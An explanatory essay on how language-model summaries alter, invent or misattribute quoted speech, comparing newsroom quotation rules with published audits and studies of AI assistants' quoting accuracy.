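# When paraphrase becomes fabrication in language model summaries of quoted speech

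## What a summary claims about a speaker

Reporters, clerks and minute-takers have long written summaries of what people said in interviews, meetings, debates and news conferences. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, now write them too. Sometimes they summarize a transcript that a user pastes in, and sometimes they answer a question about the news using articles that quote people. Summarizing speech requires dropping most of what the speaker said and rewording much of the rest, and enough of either will produce a statement that the speaker never made. Journalists, courts and computer scientists use different tests to decide when this has happened.

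A sentence in such a summary usually contains a claim about the world and a claim about a person. For example, "The minister said that exports fell" contains the claims that exports fell and that the minister said so. Either can be true without the other. If exports rose, the sentence may still accurately report the minister's mistake. It can also be right about exports but wrong about the minister, if only the minister's critics said that exports fell.

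Errors about who said something are easy to overlook because the facts may still be correct. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, catalogues errors that public broadcasters found in assistants' answers to news questions. In an answer about how the Los Angeles fires started, Microsoft's Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis that climate change had significantly increased the risk of forest fires in the region. Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, had made that claim. Checking the answer only against climate research might not reveal the error. In summaries of parliamentary debates, who took which position is often what matters most, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) sets the standard that a reader should be able to tell what the speakers said and which of them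 said it.

### Quotation, attribution and gist

A direct quotation consists of words inside quotation marks, which the writer presents as the speaker's own. In an indirect quotation, or attributed paraphrase, the writer gives the content in other words, usually after "she said that". A partial quotation is a few quoted words inside an indirect quotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) shows all three with one remark by the philosopher W. V. Quine:

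- Direct: Quine said, "Quotation has a certain anomalous feature."
- Indirect: Quine said that quotation has a certain anomalous feature.
- Partial, which philosophers call mixed: Quine said that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature".

Replacing an expression with a synonym can leave an indirect quotation true, but it generally makes a direct quotation false, because quotation marks indicate that the speaker used those exact words. A partial quotation therefore makes two claims about the speaker, that they said something with this meaning and that they used the quoted words in saying it. Newsroom rules determine how exact the quoted words must be, and they allow some leeway. For example, the LibreTexts journalism textbook *Art of Clarity* lets a reporter delete an "um" from a direct quotation but forbids any tidying that changes the meaning.

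A paraphrase and a direct quotation look similar on the page. McGraw Hill's *Journalism Today*, a school textbook, describes paraphrasing a direct quotation as revising the sentence, removing the quotation marks, adding "he said" or "she said", and changing the pronouns where necessary. If a writer revises the sentence but forgets to remove the marks, the result looks exactly like a direct quotation.

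An attribution is the part of a sentence that identifies whose statement or opinion is being reported, such as "Jean Davis said" in the LibreTexts example "Jean Davis said her husband was a lifelong Orioles fan". Attributions can be nested, which makes them easy to lose. In the same textbook's invented news conference about a burglary, a police officer says the restaurant's owner told police that the owner does not know how the burglars got into the safe, because only employees have the code. The textbook's model partial quotation attributes the words about the code to the officer and omits the owner. The officer did say those words, but the reader can no longer tell whose explanation they were.

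A hedge is a word or clause that limits a claim, such as "may", "I think" or "if the weather holds". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the certainty that a text expresses as separate from the truth of its claims. In one of its examples, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone. A language model's paraphrase dropped the hedge and gave the disease as the explanation. The patient may well have had the disease, but the radiologist had not said so.

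A good paraphrase is supposed to preserve the gist, the essential meaning of a statement as opposed to its wording. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory, people store both a verbatim trace and a gist trace of what they read or hear, and often rely more on the gist. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* illustrates this with the sentence "The man was bitten by the dog". A reader may remember that a dog bit a man but forget that the sentence was passive. But people can extract a gist at more than one level. *Developing a gist-extraction typology based on journalistic lead writing*, a study of how reporters open their stories, describes three rectangles of 30, 20 and 10 centimetres in a row. An observer might remember that the first is larger than the second and the second larger than the third, or only that the shapes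 get smaller from left to right. Both gists are correct, and neither includes the exact sizes. Two careful people summarizing the same speech can likewise arrive at different gists, so an instruction to "keep the gist" does not specify which details have to stay.

A summary can be extractive, made of sentences or words copied from the source, or abstractive, written as new text. *TalkLess* (2025), which presents a system for shortening recorded speech, gives an example of each. From a longer text, an extractive method might select "The meeting started at 9 AM. The budget was over by 20%." An abstractive method might produce "The 9 AM meeting revealed a 20% budget overrun." The abstractive sentence is shorter and reads better, but it adds the claim that the overrun was revealed in the meeting. That claim appears in neither extracted sentence, though it may have been in the full text. An extractive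 summary avoids such additions but can still omit a sentence the reader needed.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model asked simply for a summary normally writes an abstractive one, using the same procedure that produces all its text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a model that works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, given all the tokens before it, written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). The program then picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. For a summary, the text so far consists of the instruction, the transcript or article, and any summary already written, so earlier output influences later output. Once a summary begins "She warned that", bad news becomes a more probable continuation than good news, whatever the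 rest of the transcript contains.

A language model generates the words inside quotation marks the same way it generates any other text, by producing probable tokens. These often match the transcript, because having the transcript in the input can make its wording very probable. But the basic procedure has no separate step that copies the speaker's words or checks them against the source, so the model can quote a probable sentence that nobody said.

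The probabilities depend on both the input and the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Researchers call the information in the parameters parametric memory. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model can answer "Charles Darwin" although neither word is in the prompt. A model can also summarize a text that is not in the prompt, although Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, name summarization as a typical case in which the evidence is already there. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 famous books, once from the title and author and once from the full text with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. On average the summaries from the full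 text scored higher, but for some books, including *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory mostly did. The models did not check each summary against the book, so the study does not show which summaries had more errors. It does show that a detailed and fluent summary is not proof that the model had the text.

A model can also mix information from its memory and from the supplied passages in a single answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by taking questions that a model had answered from supplied passages, replacing a fact in the passages (typically a date) with a false one, and asking again. If the model gave the original date, it had used its memory, since the passages no longer contained that date. This happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. In the four larger models, at least 89% of these claims from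 memory still cited one of the passages, so a reader would think they came from the source. In the largest model, the rate of answering from memory was 8.5% when the researchers moved the date by a few years and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century, which suggests that a model relies more on memory when the passages are implausible. These were question-answering tests on small open models, with at most about 15 billion parameters, so they are good evidence that mixing occurs but only weak evidence of how often a current large model does it when summarizing an interview.

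Experiments on the inner workings of models also support this. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, gave three still smaller models passages containing false answers to questions that the models could answer correctly from memory. With the passage present, the models almost never gave the true answer. When the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to the models' internal activations, the true answer returned in roughly 25% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. In these models, at least, copying from the input and recalling from memory are therefore distinguishable processes, and an outside intervention can shift the balance between them, but a reader cannot tell from the finished sentence which process produced it.

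In reports of speech, the consequence depends on who is speaking. A model summarizing a new interview with a head of government has parametric memory of many of that person's thousands of published remarks. It may have no memory of a little-known local politician, but it will still have learned a lot about how local politicians talk.

### One statement in six versions

Suppose that the leader of a town council tells a reporter:

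> "If the grant isn't renewed, we may have to close the library next year. Nobody here wants that, and I think we'll find the money."

The leader and the library are invented. A language model with these two sentences in its input could produce any of the following.

| Version | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A | She said the library might close next year without the grant, but expected to find the money. | Indirect quotation |
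| B | She said the library will close next year. | Indirect quotation |
| C | "we may have to close the library next year" | Direct quotation, credited to her |
| D | "We might have to shut the library next year if the grant is not renewed." | Direct quotation, credited to her |
| E | "The library is finished." | Direct quotation, credited to her |
| F | The library may close next year if a grant is not renewed. | Plain statement, no speaker named |

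Only C matches her wording completely. Its nine words appear in her first sentence in the same order. D changes "may" to "might", "close" to "shut" and "isn't" to "is not", and moves the condition from the beginning of the sentence to the end. The only words E shares with her statement are "the library". A, B and F also differ from her wording, but they have no quotation marks to present their words as hers.

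The versions group differently when compared by meaning. Her first sentence has two hedges, the condition about the grant and the word "may". A, D and F have both in some wording. C has "may" without the condition. B has neither, and it has "will" in place of "might", a difference of one word at a point where the model had several probable continuations. E has no hedge and no date, and it does not mention closure, though most readers would presumably infer it. A smaller difference is that she said the council may "have to" close the library, which presents the closure as forced on the council. C and D include those words. In A and F the library closes, with no mention of who closes it.

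The summaries leave out most of her second sentence. A includes her expectation that the council will find the money, but changes "I think" to "expected", and no version includes her remark that nobody wants the closure. *Quotations*, an ethics guide for journalists from the Online News Association, points out that some selection is unavoidable because a reporter cannot print an hour of talk. It gives the example of a president who says "I will go to war … but only if necessary" and whom a reporter quotes as saying "I will go to war." C drops a condition in the same way, although hers came at the start of the sentence.

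Versions A to E all name the council leader as the speaker. F names no speaker, so it contains a claim about the library but none about her. If the grant lapsed and the library shut the following spring, the closure would bear on F and on the part of B about the library. It would not show whether she said what B attributes to her, which only a recording or a witness could settle. AI assistants also give answers in the form of F. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* records that Copilot, asked about NATO, stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. The source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, and Czech Radio's evaluator objected that Copilot had turned an interviewee's words into facts.

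## What quotation marks promise

Versions C, D and E of the council leader's remark are all in quotation marks, which present the text as her words, but only C keeps her wording. Journalists have long disputed how far a writer may depart from a speaker's words and still use quotation marks, and news organizations have adopted different rules.

### Newsroom rules

The Associated Press (2024), the American news agency, forbids its journalists to alter quotations, even to correct grammar or word usage. They may paraphrase an ungrammatical or unclear remark if the paraphrase is "completely true to the original quote", and should drop a remark that is too unclear to paraphrase. According to News Literacy Matters, most print news organizations subscribe to the agency's stylebook, which contains the same prohibition. Michelle MacAfee, a former reporter for the Canadian Press, quotes one exception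 in the stylebook, which allows reporters to replace a minor slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, but only with "extreme caution".

The rule dates only to 1990, according to *Getting to the source*, a textbook chapter from NC State University. Before that, the stylebook advised that quotes "normally should be corrected" to remove spoken errors that would embarrass the source. The chapter also points out a possible conflict between the rule and the stylebook's instruction not to write "gonna" or "wanna" except to convey emphasis. Nearly everyone says these words, so a reporter who hears "gonna" and writes "going to" follows that instruction but arguably breaks the rule.

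The Canadian Press tells its reporters to quote people verbatim "and in standard English", two demands that often conflict. Under its stylebook, according to MacAfee, reporters should correct obvious slips of grammar that would be "needlessly embarrassing" and remove "ahs", routine vulgarities and meaningless repetitions, but may revise nothing else. The STU Writing Centre's *Using Sources in Journalism*, a student handout adapted from the stylebook's 2013 edition, adds that reporters who have not recorded the words should paraphrase them rather than try to reconstruct them from memory.

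Reuters' *Standards & Values* calls quotes "sacrosanct". Reporters may delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same, and correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", but they may not reword an entire phrase. The New York Times guidelines, as quoted in Northeastern University's *Whose Quotes Get Cleaned Up?* (2026), similarly tell writers to omit "extraneous syllables like 'um'" and let them "judiciously delete false starts".

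The three news agencies' written rules differ fairly little. All three forbid reporters to reword a phrase to make it read better, though they disagree over fillers and bad grammar. Individual journalists have defended much looser practice. Sue O'Brien, a media ethics professor whom the Denver Post had just hired as an editor, told Germer (1995), in *Are Quotes Sacred?*, that cleaning up a quote by leaving out words or using a contraction was very common, and that it differed from changing the words people use. David Hayes, a Toronto magazine writer, described a quotation that combined two sentences from a conversation in a car with three from an interview in an office. He considered it true because the meaning was accurate. In the Ryerson Review of Journalism, one interviewee said that many reporters write down key words and fill in the rest at the office, and that this was acceptable as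 long as the result had "the flavor of what's said".

American newspapers once treated quotations even more loosely. Reporters who covered Congress in the 1950s recalled that members would often explain how they had voted and trust the reporter to write a statement for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*. The paper informally surveyed editors in 1989, after a federal appeals court ruled that altering a public figure's quotations was not libelous if the meaning survived, and most held themselves to a higher standard. A Washington Post editor said that "you do not change quotes", and the editors of the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times said much the same. Jack Fuller of the Chicago Tribune mentioned a "grand tradition of saving people from their grammatical lapses", but most editors said they would now paraphrase an ungrammatical remark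 or quote only part of it. The paper attributed the change to tape recorders and television cameras, presumably because other people could now play the words back.

### The argument for exact words

The case for the strict rule assumes that readers take quotation marks literally. Susan Feeney, a political reporter at the Dallas Morning News, told Germer that quotation marks tell the reader "this is exactly what the person said". Tom O'Hara of the Palm Beach Post thought readers were less literal and expected a newspaper to turn "gonna" into "going to". Both were journalists guessing about readers. *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations* (Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan, 2013) reports an experiment in which direct speech left people with a stronger memory of a sentence's exact wording than indirect speech did. This suggests that readers are more likely to remember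 a changed word if it appears inside quotation marks, though it does not establish that they believe the quoted wording is exact.

The second premise is that readers cannot check a quotation. They don't have the recording or the notes, and even the editors in the 1989 survey said altered quotations can be difficult to detect. With a paraphrase, readers at least know that the reporter chose the words.

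Finally, defenders of the rule argue that small liberties lead to larger ones. The Online News Association recommends making as few changes as possible, so that reporters don't get into the habit of "playing looser and looser with quotes". Hayes's spliced quotation is an example of where such a habit can lead. But it is doubtful that small liberties generally lead to larger ones. American newspapers became stricter between the 1950s and 1989, and the Canadian Press permits a short list of repairs and forbids the rest.

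There is better evidence for a related worry, that reporters clean up quotes unevenly. Linda Robertson, a Miami Herald sportswriter, told Germer that the custom of cleaning up quotes disappears when journalists want to "nail somebody". In February 2026 the New York Times printed a remark by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with its "um"s and "ah"s intact, in an article critical of her performance at a security conference. Rahul Bhargava of Northeastern University then searched 36,045 quotes from 8,066 articles that 45 American news sites published on the same day. Eight of the quotes contained "um", and hers was the only one from a politician. Bhargava had no recordings to compare them with, so he could not tell how many "um"s reporters had removed, and some of the quotes presumably came from written statements. But the count does show that the Times treated her unusually. Printing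 everyone's "um"s or nobody's would have avoided the unfairness, so the case supports a uniform rule more clearly than a strict one.

### The "duty to die" misquote

A misquotation of Richard Lamm, then governor of Colorado, shows how much damage small changes can do. As Germer tells it, the Denver Post quoted him as saying, "You got a duty to die and get out of the way." Lamm had actually said "We've got a duty to die and get out of the way", continuing in the same sentence "with all of our machines and artificial hearts". He ended by saying that this would let "our kids" build a reasonable life. The reporter had guessed at a word he could not hear clearly, and an editor had removed an ellipsis.

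By saying "we", Lamm included himself among the people who had the duty. Changing the word to "you" turned the remark into an instruction to others. Lamm had been talking about using technology such as machines and artificial hearts to prolong life, but without those words he seemed to be telling old people to die. The Associated Press picked up the quotation and it spread across the country. The New York Daily News ran the headline "Aged Are Told to Drop Dead", and a Boston Globe cartoon showed Lamm kicking the elderly off a cliff. The misquote still appeared occasionally more than ten years later.

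None of the newsroom rules above would let a reporter guess at a word, so the Lamm case is weak evidence against correcting a speaker's grammar. It is much better evidence for the premise about checking, because every newspaper that reprinted the line relied on the Denver Post's quotation marks, and so did their readers. Restoring "We've" would have fixed only half the problem, because the shortened sentence would still have left out Lamm's mention of the machines.

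### Speech that does not fit the page

If reporters applied the strict rule to every sound a speaker makes, few people would want to read the quotations. Carvajal (1991), in *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?*, recounts an example from Donald Fry of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. Fry had interviewed Murray Kempton, a columnist with a precise and elegant style, and in the verbatim transcript Kempton answered, "Well, I mean, you know . . ." Fry believed that all quotes are cleaned up as the reporter listens, takes notes, and deciphers the notes, and again before publication. If Fry was right, a reporter working without a recording never has an unaltered quotation and can only decide which further changes to accept.

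An exact quotation can also demean the speaker and mislead readers about them. In 2016 a Houston Chronicle columnist quoted Carlos Gomez, a baseball player who grew up in the Dominican Republic, as saying of his team's supporters, "The fans be angry. They be disappointed." Gomez said he felt singled out. According to News Literacy Matters, the Chronicle's editor, Nancy Barnes, reviewed the Associated Press rules and found them "less than adequate" for a community full of immigrants. Paul Isom, who wrote the NC State University chapter, reports from his own research that grammatical mistakes and regional dialect make a quoted person seem less intelligent to readers.

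Correcting speakers' grammar can also harm them. Fry recalled Indigenous Alaskans who complained to a local newspaper's editorial board that the paper had turned their spare English into standard English. The Philadelphia Inquirer let editors repair minor errors when a desirable quotation would be confusing or "would make the speaker look foolish". Thomas Ferrick, who covered poverty for the paper, told Carvajal that editors used this rule to remove phrases such as "I be waiting" from his stories. The Canadian Press stylebook gives a Newfoundland fisherman's "We don't want our money took to Toronto" as an example of wording worth preserving. MacAfee, who covered the province for three years, asked herself why she should repair the premier's slips and leave the fisherman's alone.

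Those who favour the strict rule reply that a reporter can handle all of this without changing the words inside the marks. Feeney would use partial quotations, quoting only the words that came out clearly. Gene Miller of the Miami Herald would call the speaker back and ask for the sentence again. Mary Creane, a longtime Boston Globe editor, told Northeastern University that she would mark even a missing "um" with an ellipsis so that readers could see the cut.

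The most common reply is to paraphrase, and a 2013 New York Times column shows how that might help. Maureen Dowd quoted Chirlane McCray, whose husband was running for mayor of New York, on a rival candidate, Christine Quinn. Language Log's *Journalistic quotation accuracy* (2013) compares the column with the recording. McCray first said that Quinn was not speaking to the concerns of women with young children, and later that Quinn was not someone you could talk to "about those things". Dowd reversed the two remarks and printed them as one continuous quotation. The Times later replaced it with a much fuller version and added a correction. Some readers thought the splice had sharpened a dig at Quinn for having no children, while others saw no such hint in either version. One commenter said that the same paragraph would have been a fair summary of McCray's views if written as an indirect quotation,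 in which case removing the quotation marks would have been enough.

Paraphrase loses the speaker's voice, which is why the stylebook includes the fisherman's sentence. Another commenter on the same blog recalled that some science fiction fans used to type hyphens over their quotation marks to show that the words were only approximate. A mark like that might have spared newspapers the choice between exact quotation and paraphrase, but they don't have one.

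Translation is harder, because no translated quotation is verbatim. If the council leader had spoken in Welsh, none of version C's nine words would be hers. The Associated Press asks for a faithful translation and, where appropriate, a note of the language spoken. Reuters wants an idiomatic translation whose tone matches the original, and warns its journalists against "pedantic literalness". Even a conscientious translator can lose a lot. Murray Dubin, who covered ethnic communities for the Philadelphia Inquirer, told Carvajal that a long, emotional answer from a Cambodian or a Pole would come back through the interpreter as a flat "no", so he used as few direct quotes as possible.

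Quotation marks around a translation can only mean that the sentence is equivalent to what the speaker said, so it matters more that the reader knows it was translated. The risk grows when someone translates the words back into the original language. Reuters gives the example of a French politician who speaks to an American newspaper. Anyone who translates the printed English back into French will almost certainly get the words wrong, so Reuters recommends reported speech instead. A language model faces the same problem when it answers a question in French using an English-language article about a French politician, and the sentence it produces may look to the reader like the original.

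### How accurately journalists quote

Editors' accounts of their rules are poor evidence of what ends up in print. For *Quoting Practices in Written Journalism* (2017), the Finnish researcher Lauri Haapanen therefore collected recordings of journalists' interviews and the resulting articles, then asked the journalists what they had done. In a later article, Haapanen argues that the demand for transparency has led journalists to disclose only socially acceptable practices. The 1989 survey could easily have the same bias.

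The linguist Adrienne Lehrer of the University of Arizona checked quotations against tape recordings. According to a 1991 article in the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, she found that 40% of the quotes in national publications' coverage of the 1984 presidential debates were not verbatim. For Arizona newspaper reporters and writers for the university's own publications, the figure was 90%. The article gives no sample sizes and does not explain whether a missing "um" counted as an error, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

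Lehrer judged most of the errors trivial and none of them deliberate. One writer had "landscaping" where the speaker said "greenery". Other errors were larger. A candidate's question about whether "we" would be better off became a statement of what the real question was, and "Spanish" became "Mexican". Lehrer blamed memory, saying that people can hold the exact words of about one clause, then keep its meaning and discard the wording to make room for the next. This fits the distinction between verbatim and gist memory, and it explains how an honest reporter can write down a paraphrase and believe it is a quotation.

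Reporters still seem to quote inexactly even when a recording is easily available. In Language Log's *Approximate quotations* (2012), the linguist Mark Liberman compared press coverage of a campaign speech by Mitt Romney with the recording. He expected reporters to be especially careful because the video was online the same day, dozens of journalists were covering the event, and partisans would be looking for mistakes. Every quotation he checked was approximate, even allowing for the removal of false starts. Romney had said, "We must restore, and I will restore, work into welfare." USA Today printed "work for welfare", the Washington Post "work in welfare" and the New York Daily News "work to welfare".

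These differences hardly matter, but another one in the same coverage does. The Waukee Patch, a local news site, quoted Romney as wanting to make sure "the tax rates aren't raised", but he had been talking about tax rates on small business. Counting inexact quotations gives that omission the same weight as a changed preposition. Liberman examined a single speech, not a random sample, so his result cannot serve as an error rate.

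Tillinghast cites six older surveys in which journalists' sources found errors in 40% to 60% of straight news articles. Misquotes were only one of 14 error categories, alongside misspelled names and wrong ages, and the sources themselves judged what counted as an error, so these percentages are not rates of misquotation.

Together, Lehrer's and Liberman's comparisons suggest that inexact direct quotations are common in journalism and that most of them do little harm. A language model could get many quotations slightly wrong and still match that record. But that standard is too low for a model that has a transcript. Lehrer's reporters got words wrong because they were relying on memory. A model summarizing a pasted interview has every word in its input, so it should be compared with a reporter who has the transcript open.

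### Versions D and E under the rules

The Canadian Press, Reuters and the New York Times allow some repairs to quotations, but the council leader's two sentences contain no "um", false start or grammatical slip to repair. Version D swaps words and reorders the clauses in a sentence that was fit to print as she spoke it, so it fails under the lenient agency rules as well as the strict one.

D would pass only under the looser standards that some journalists described for their own work. O'Brien might have forgiven "is not" for "isn't", but she wanted reporters to use the speaker's words, which rules out "shut". Hayes asked only that the meaning be accurate and could have accepted the whole sentence, as could the reporters who fill in a quotation from key words. All of them would have to decide whether "might" makes the closure sound less likely than "may" does. Under the strict rule, the writer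 avoids that question by removing the quotation marks: she said the council might have to shut the library next year if the grant was not renewed.

Version E fails all of these standards, including Hayes's, because she described a possible closure that she expected to avoid. Poynter (2015) advises reporters to tidy up a quote "rather than make someone sound stupid", but warns that adding language is more dangerous than taking it out. E consists almost entirely of added language. *Handle Quotations with Care*, a memo on standards at the American broadcaster PBS, distinguishes condensing a remark from creating a statement the speaker never made, which remains wrong even if it sounds like the speaker.

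Lines like E can become very popular. The baseball manager Leo Durocher is famous for "Nice guys finish last". The sportswriter Leonard Koppett told the Los Angeles Times that Durocher had actually pointed at the rival manager Mel Ott and said, "He's a nice guy, and he's in last place." The printed version turned a remark about one man into a general rule. Durocher liked it and later adopted it as his motto, though he had not said it that day.

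In 2026, The New York Times corrected a quotation it had attributed to the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Quoting New York Times Editors’ Note*, the paper explained that the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views that the AI had "rendered as a quotation". The editors faulted the reporter for not checking what the tool returned. The paper replaced the remark with words from a speech Poilievre had given in April.

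## How often language models alter or invent quotations, and why

Language models have attributed invented quotes to many people, including Poilievre. Public broadcasters have counted misquotations in AI assistants' answers about the news, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University have measured how accurately newer models copy from documents. The error rates range from zero to about one quote in three, depending on the model and the task.

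### Four kinds of misquotation

Twenty-two public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in May and June 2025, and their journalists checked the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results, including examples of fabricated, altered, misattributed and unmarked quotes.

When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham went on strike, the answer contained both fabricated and altered quotes. According to Perplexity, the trade union Unite called the council's plans an "assault on wages and working conditions", and a council spokesperson said, "We have taken measures to support Birmingham City Council employees" affected by the changes. Neither quotation is in the BBC articles that Perplexity cited, and the BBC could not find either one elsewhere. Unions and councils say similar things in most pay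 disputes, so a reader would have little reason to doubt the quotations.

Perplexity also quoted Sharon Graham, Unite's general secretary. She had really spoken about the pay cuts, but Perplexity changed nearly every phrase except the figure:

| Graham's words in the BBC article | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|
| can't afford to have | cannot withstand |
| savage pay cuts | drastic pay reductions |
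| of up to £8,000 | of up to £8,000 |
| with no mitigation | without any compensation |

This would be nearly fair as an indirect quotation. But Graham chose the word "savage", and "compensation" suggests money, while "mitigation" could include other help, such as a transfer to a different job.

Other alterations do more damage. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Perplexity misquoted a European Parliament statement, ending the quotation with the claim that the membership criteria "remain unmet". Parliament had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The change turned a principle into a finding about Türkiye. Perplexity also left out whose statement it was.

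Some changes resemble the tidying of quotations that newsrooms argue about. A speaker in a Radio France comedy segment said "c'était pas", dropping the "ne" that written French requires. Gemini quoted this as "ce n'est pas", which restores the "ne" but changes the tense from past to present. It also ended the quotation with "non, non", which is not in the broadcaster's transcript. Reuters might accept the grammatical correction, but no newsroom rule would allow the change of tense or the added words.

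A language model can reproduce a quotation word for word but attribute it to the wrong person. A ChatGPT response to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT attributed to Volodymyr Zelensky a description of Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States as "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, had said it, and the article that ChatGPT cited named her as the speaker. Anyone who searched the article for the phrase would have found it and might not have checked who said it.

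The fourth error is omitting quotation marks. NPR, the American public radio network, asked Perplexity why Zelensky does not wear suits and found that the answer did not distinguish direct quotes from paraphrases. NPR called this misleading and said it could count as plagiarism. Readers of such an answer mistake a speaker's exact words for the assistant's own.

All four errors could occur in quoting the council leader. Version D is an altered quote and version E is a fabricated one. Version C would be a misattributed quote if a summary credited her nine words to the leader of the opposition, and an unmarked quote if the summary included them in its own sentence without quotation marks.

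### The broadcasters' counts

The BBC made the first count, using answers the same four assistants gave in December 2024. Of the quotes they attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

The larger study in 2025 covered 18 countries and 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the assistants 30 core questions, which the organizers had chosen from real audience questions, and told them to use its own sources where possible. Journalists then checked whether any direct quotes matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with it. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, and the published figures imply about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined.

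The BBC's 13% is a share of quotes and the later study's 12% is a share of answers, so comparing them can't show whether quoting improved. An answer with five quotes, one of them badly wrong, counts once in the later study, so the share of individual quotes with significant problems was probably below 12%. On the other hand, the 12% leaves out answers whose quotes the journalists rated as having only "some issues". When the EBU compared only the BBC's answers from both rounds, the share with significant accuracy problems of any kind fell from 31% to 25%, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The BBC had also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

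How often users see a misquotation also depends on how often the assistant quotes anyone. Only about 39% of the 2,709 answers to core questions contained a direct quote, and roughly one in twenty of all answers contained a seriously faulty one. Copilot quoted in 28% of its answers and Perplexity in 46%. Copilot's lower rate of quoting made its users even less likely to see a misquotation.

Gemini's 20% may partly reflect its poor sourcing. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and they could not confirm a quotation from a link that led to the wrong page. For example, when Gemini quoted the Radio France segment, it linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph.

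In the BBC's part of the study, the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity gave users no choice of model. Newer models have since replaced these, and the EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. The 12% figure is best read as describing free assistants in mid-2025.

### Copying from a text the model has

In a more recent study of a narrower task, *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 questions about preventing and treating heart disease and diabetes, each with sections of American clinical guidelines. They told the models to follow every clinical claim with a short quote copied exactly from one of those sections. A program then searched the cited section for the quote, ignoring differences in capitalization and minor symbols and allowing an ellipsis in the middle.

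The researchers also tested whether each genuine quote supported the claim it accompanied. Another language model made that judgment, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. The results for eight of the fourteen models show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

| Model | Quotes found in the cited section | Claims with a genuine quote that the quotes fully supported |
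|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 44.1% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 78.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.8% |

Eleven of the fourteen models copied well, with 94.5% to 100% of their quotes passing the search. All 1,065 quotes from Claude Opus 5 passed. The three models that did worse were all lightweight, and about a third of GPT-4.1 mini's quotes failed even though the guidelines were in its input. Small models are not always this unreliable, since GPT-5 mini, a newer one from the same company, did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4. Some of the failures may have been real quotes that the model credited to the wrong section, because the program searched only the section cited.

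Claude Opus 5 copied its quotes perfectly, but they fully supported just over a third of the accompanying claims. In one answer, it wrote that a woman should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote recommended counselling and gave the dose, but did not mention the twelfth week. In most of the shortfalls, a genuine quote similarly supported only part of the claim. Across all fourteen models, only two claims contradicted their quotes.

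The missing support was usually in the guidelines, but Claude Opus 5 had not quoted it. When Zhang and colleagues searched the supplied sections for it, the share of all the model's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A summary of the council leader's remark could also quote too little. If it stated that the library's future depended on the grant and offered version C as proof, the quotation would be genuine, but her nine words do not mention the grant.

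These results concern documents, and speech is probably harder to quote. Guidelines are edited prose, whereas a transcript has false starts, interruptions and several speakers, which make tidying more likely. The researchers also asked for exact wording, which people who want a summary seldom do. They describe their set-up as close to a best case because the answer was always in the supplied material. The study is strong evidence that current models can quote a text accurately when told to. The broadcasters' figures, though older, are more informative about how often assistants do so unprompted.

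### Misquotations that reached print

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a running list of journalists' mistakes with AI in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). The list cannot be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out the false quotations that reporters caught in time. It is more useful for working out how false quotations got into stories. In some cases the journalist had asked for a summary, so there was an original to compare with the result. In others the tool was helping the journalist write.

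The Poilievre quotation came from a summary, and it got his meaning wrong as well as his wording. The New York Times first printed that he called members of parliament who had changed parties "turncoats" and said they "should resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". In the April speech that the paper now quotes instead, he said that "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". Demanding that politicians resign is different from proposing that voters be able to remove them. If the speech reflects his position, the summary would have been misleading even without quotation marks. According to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a reader named Iris looked for the quote in Poilievre's March speeches, didn't find it, and asked the reporter on social media the day after it was printed where it came from. The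 correction took more than two weeks.

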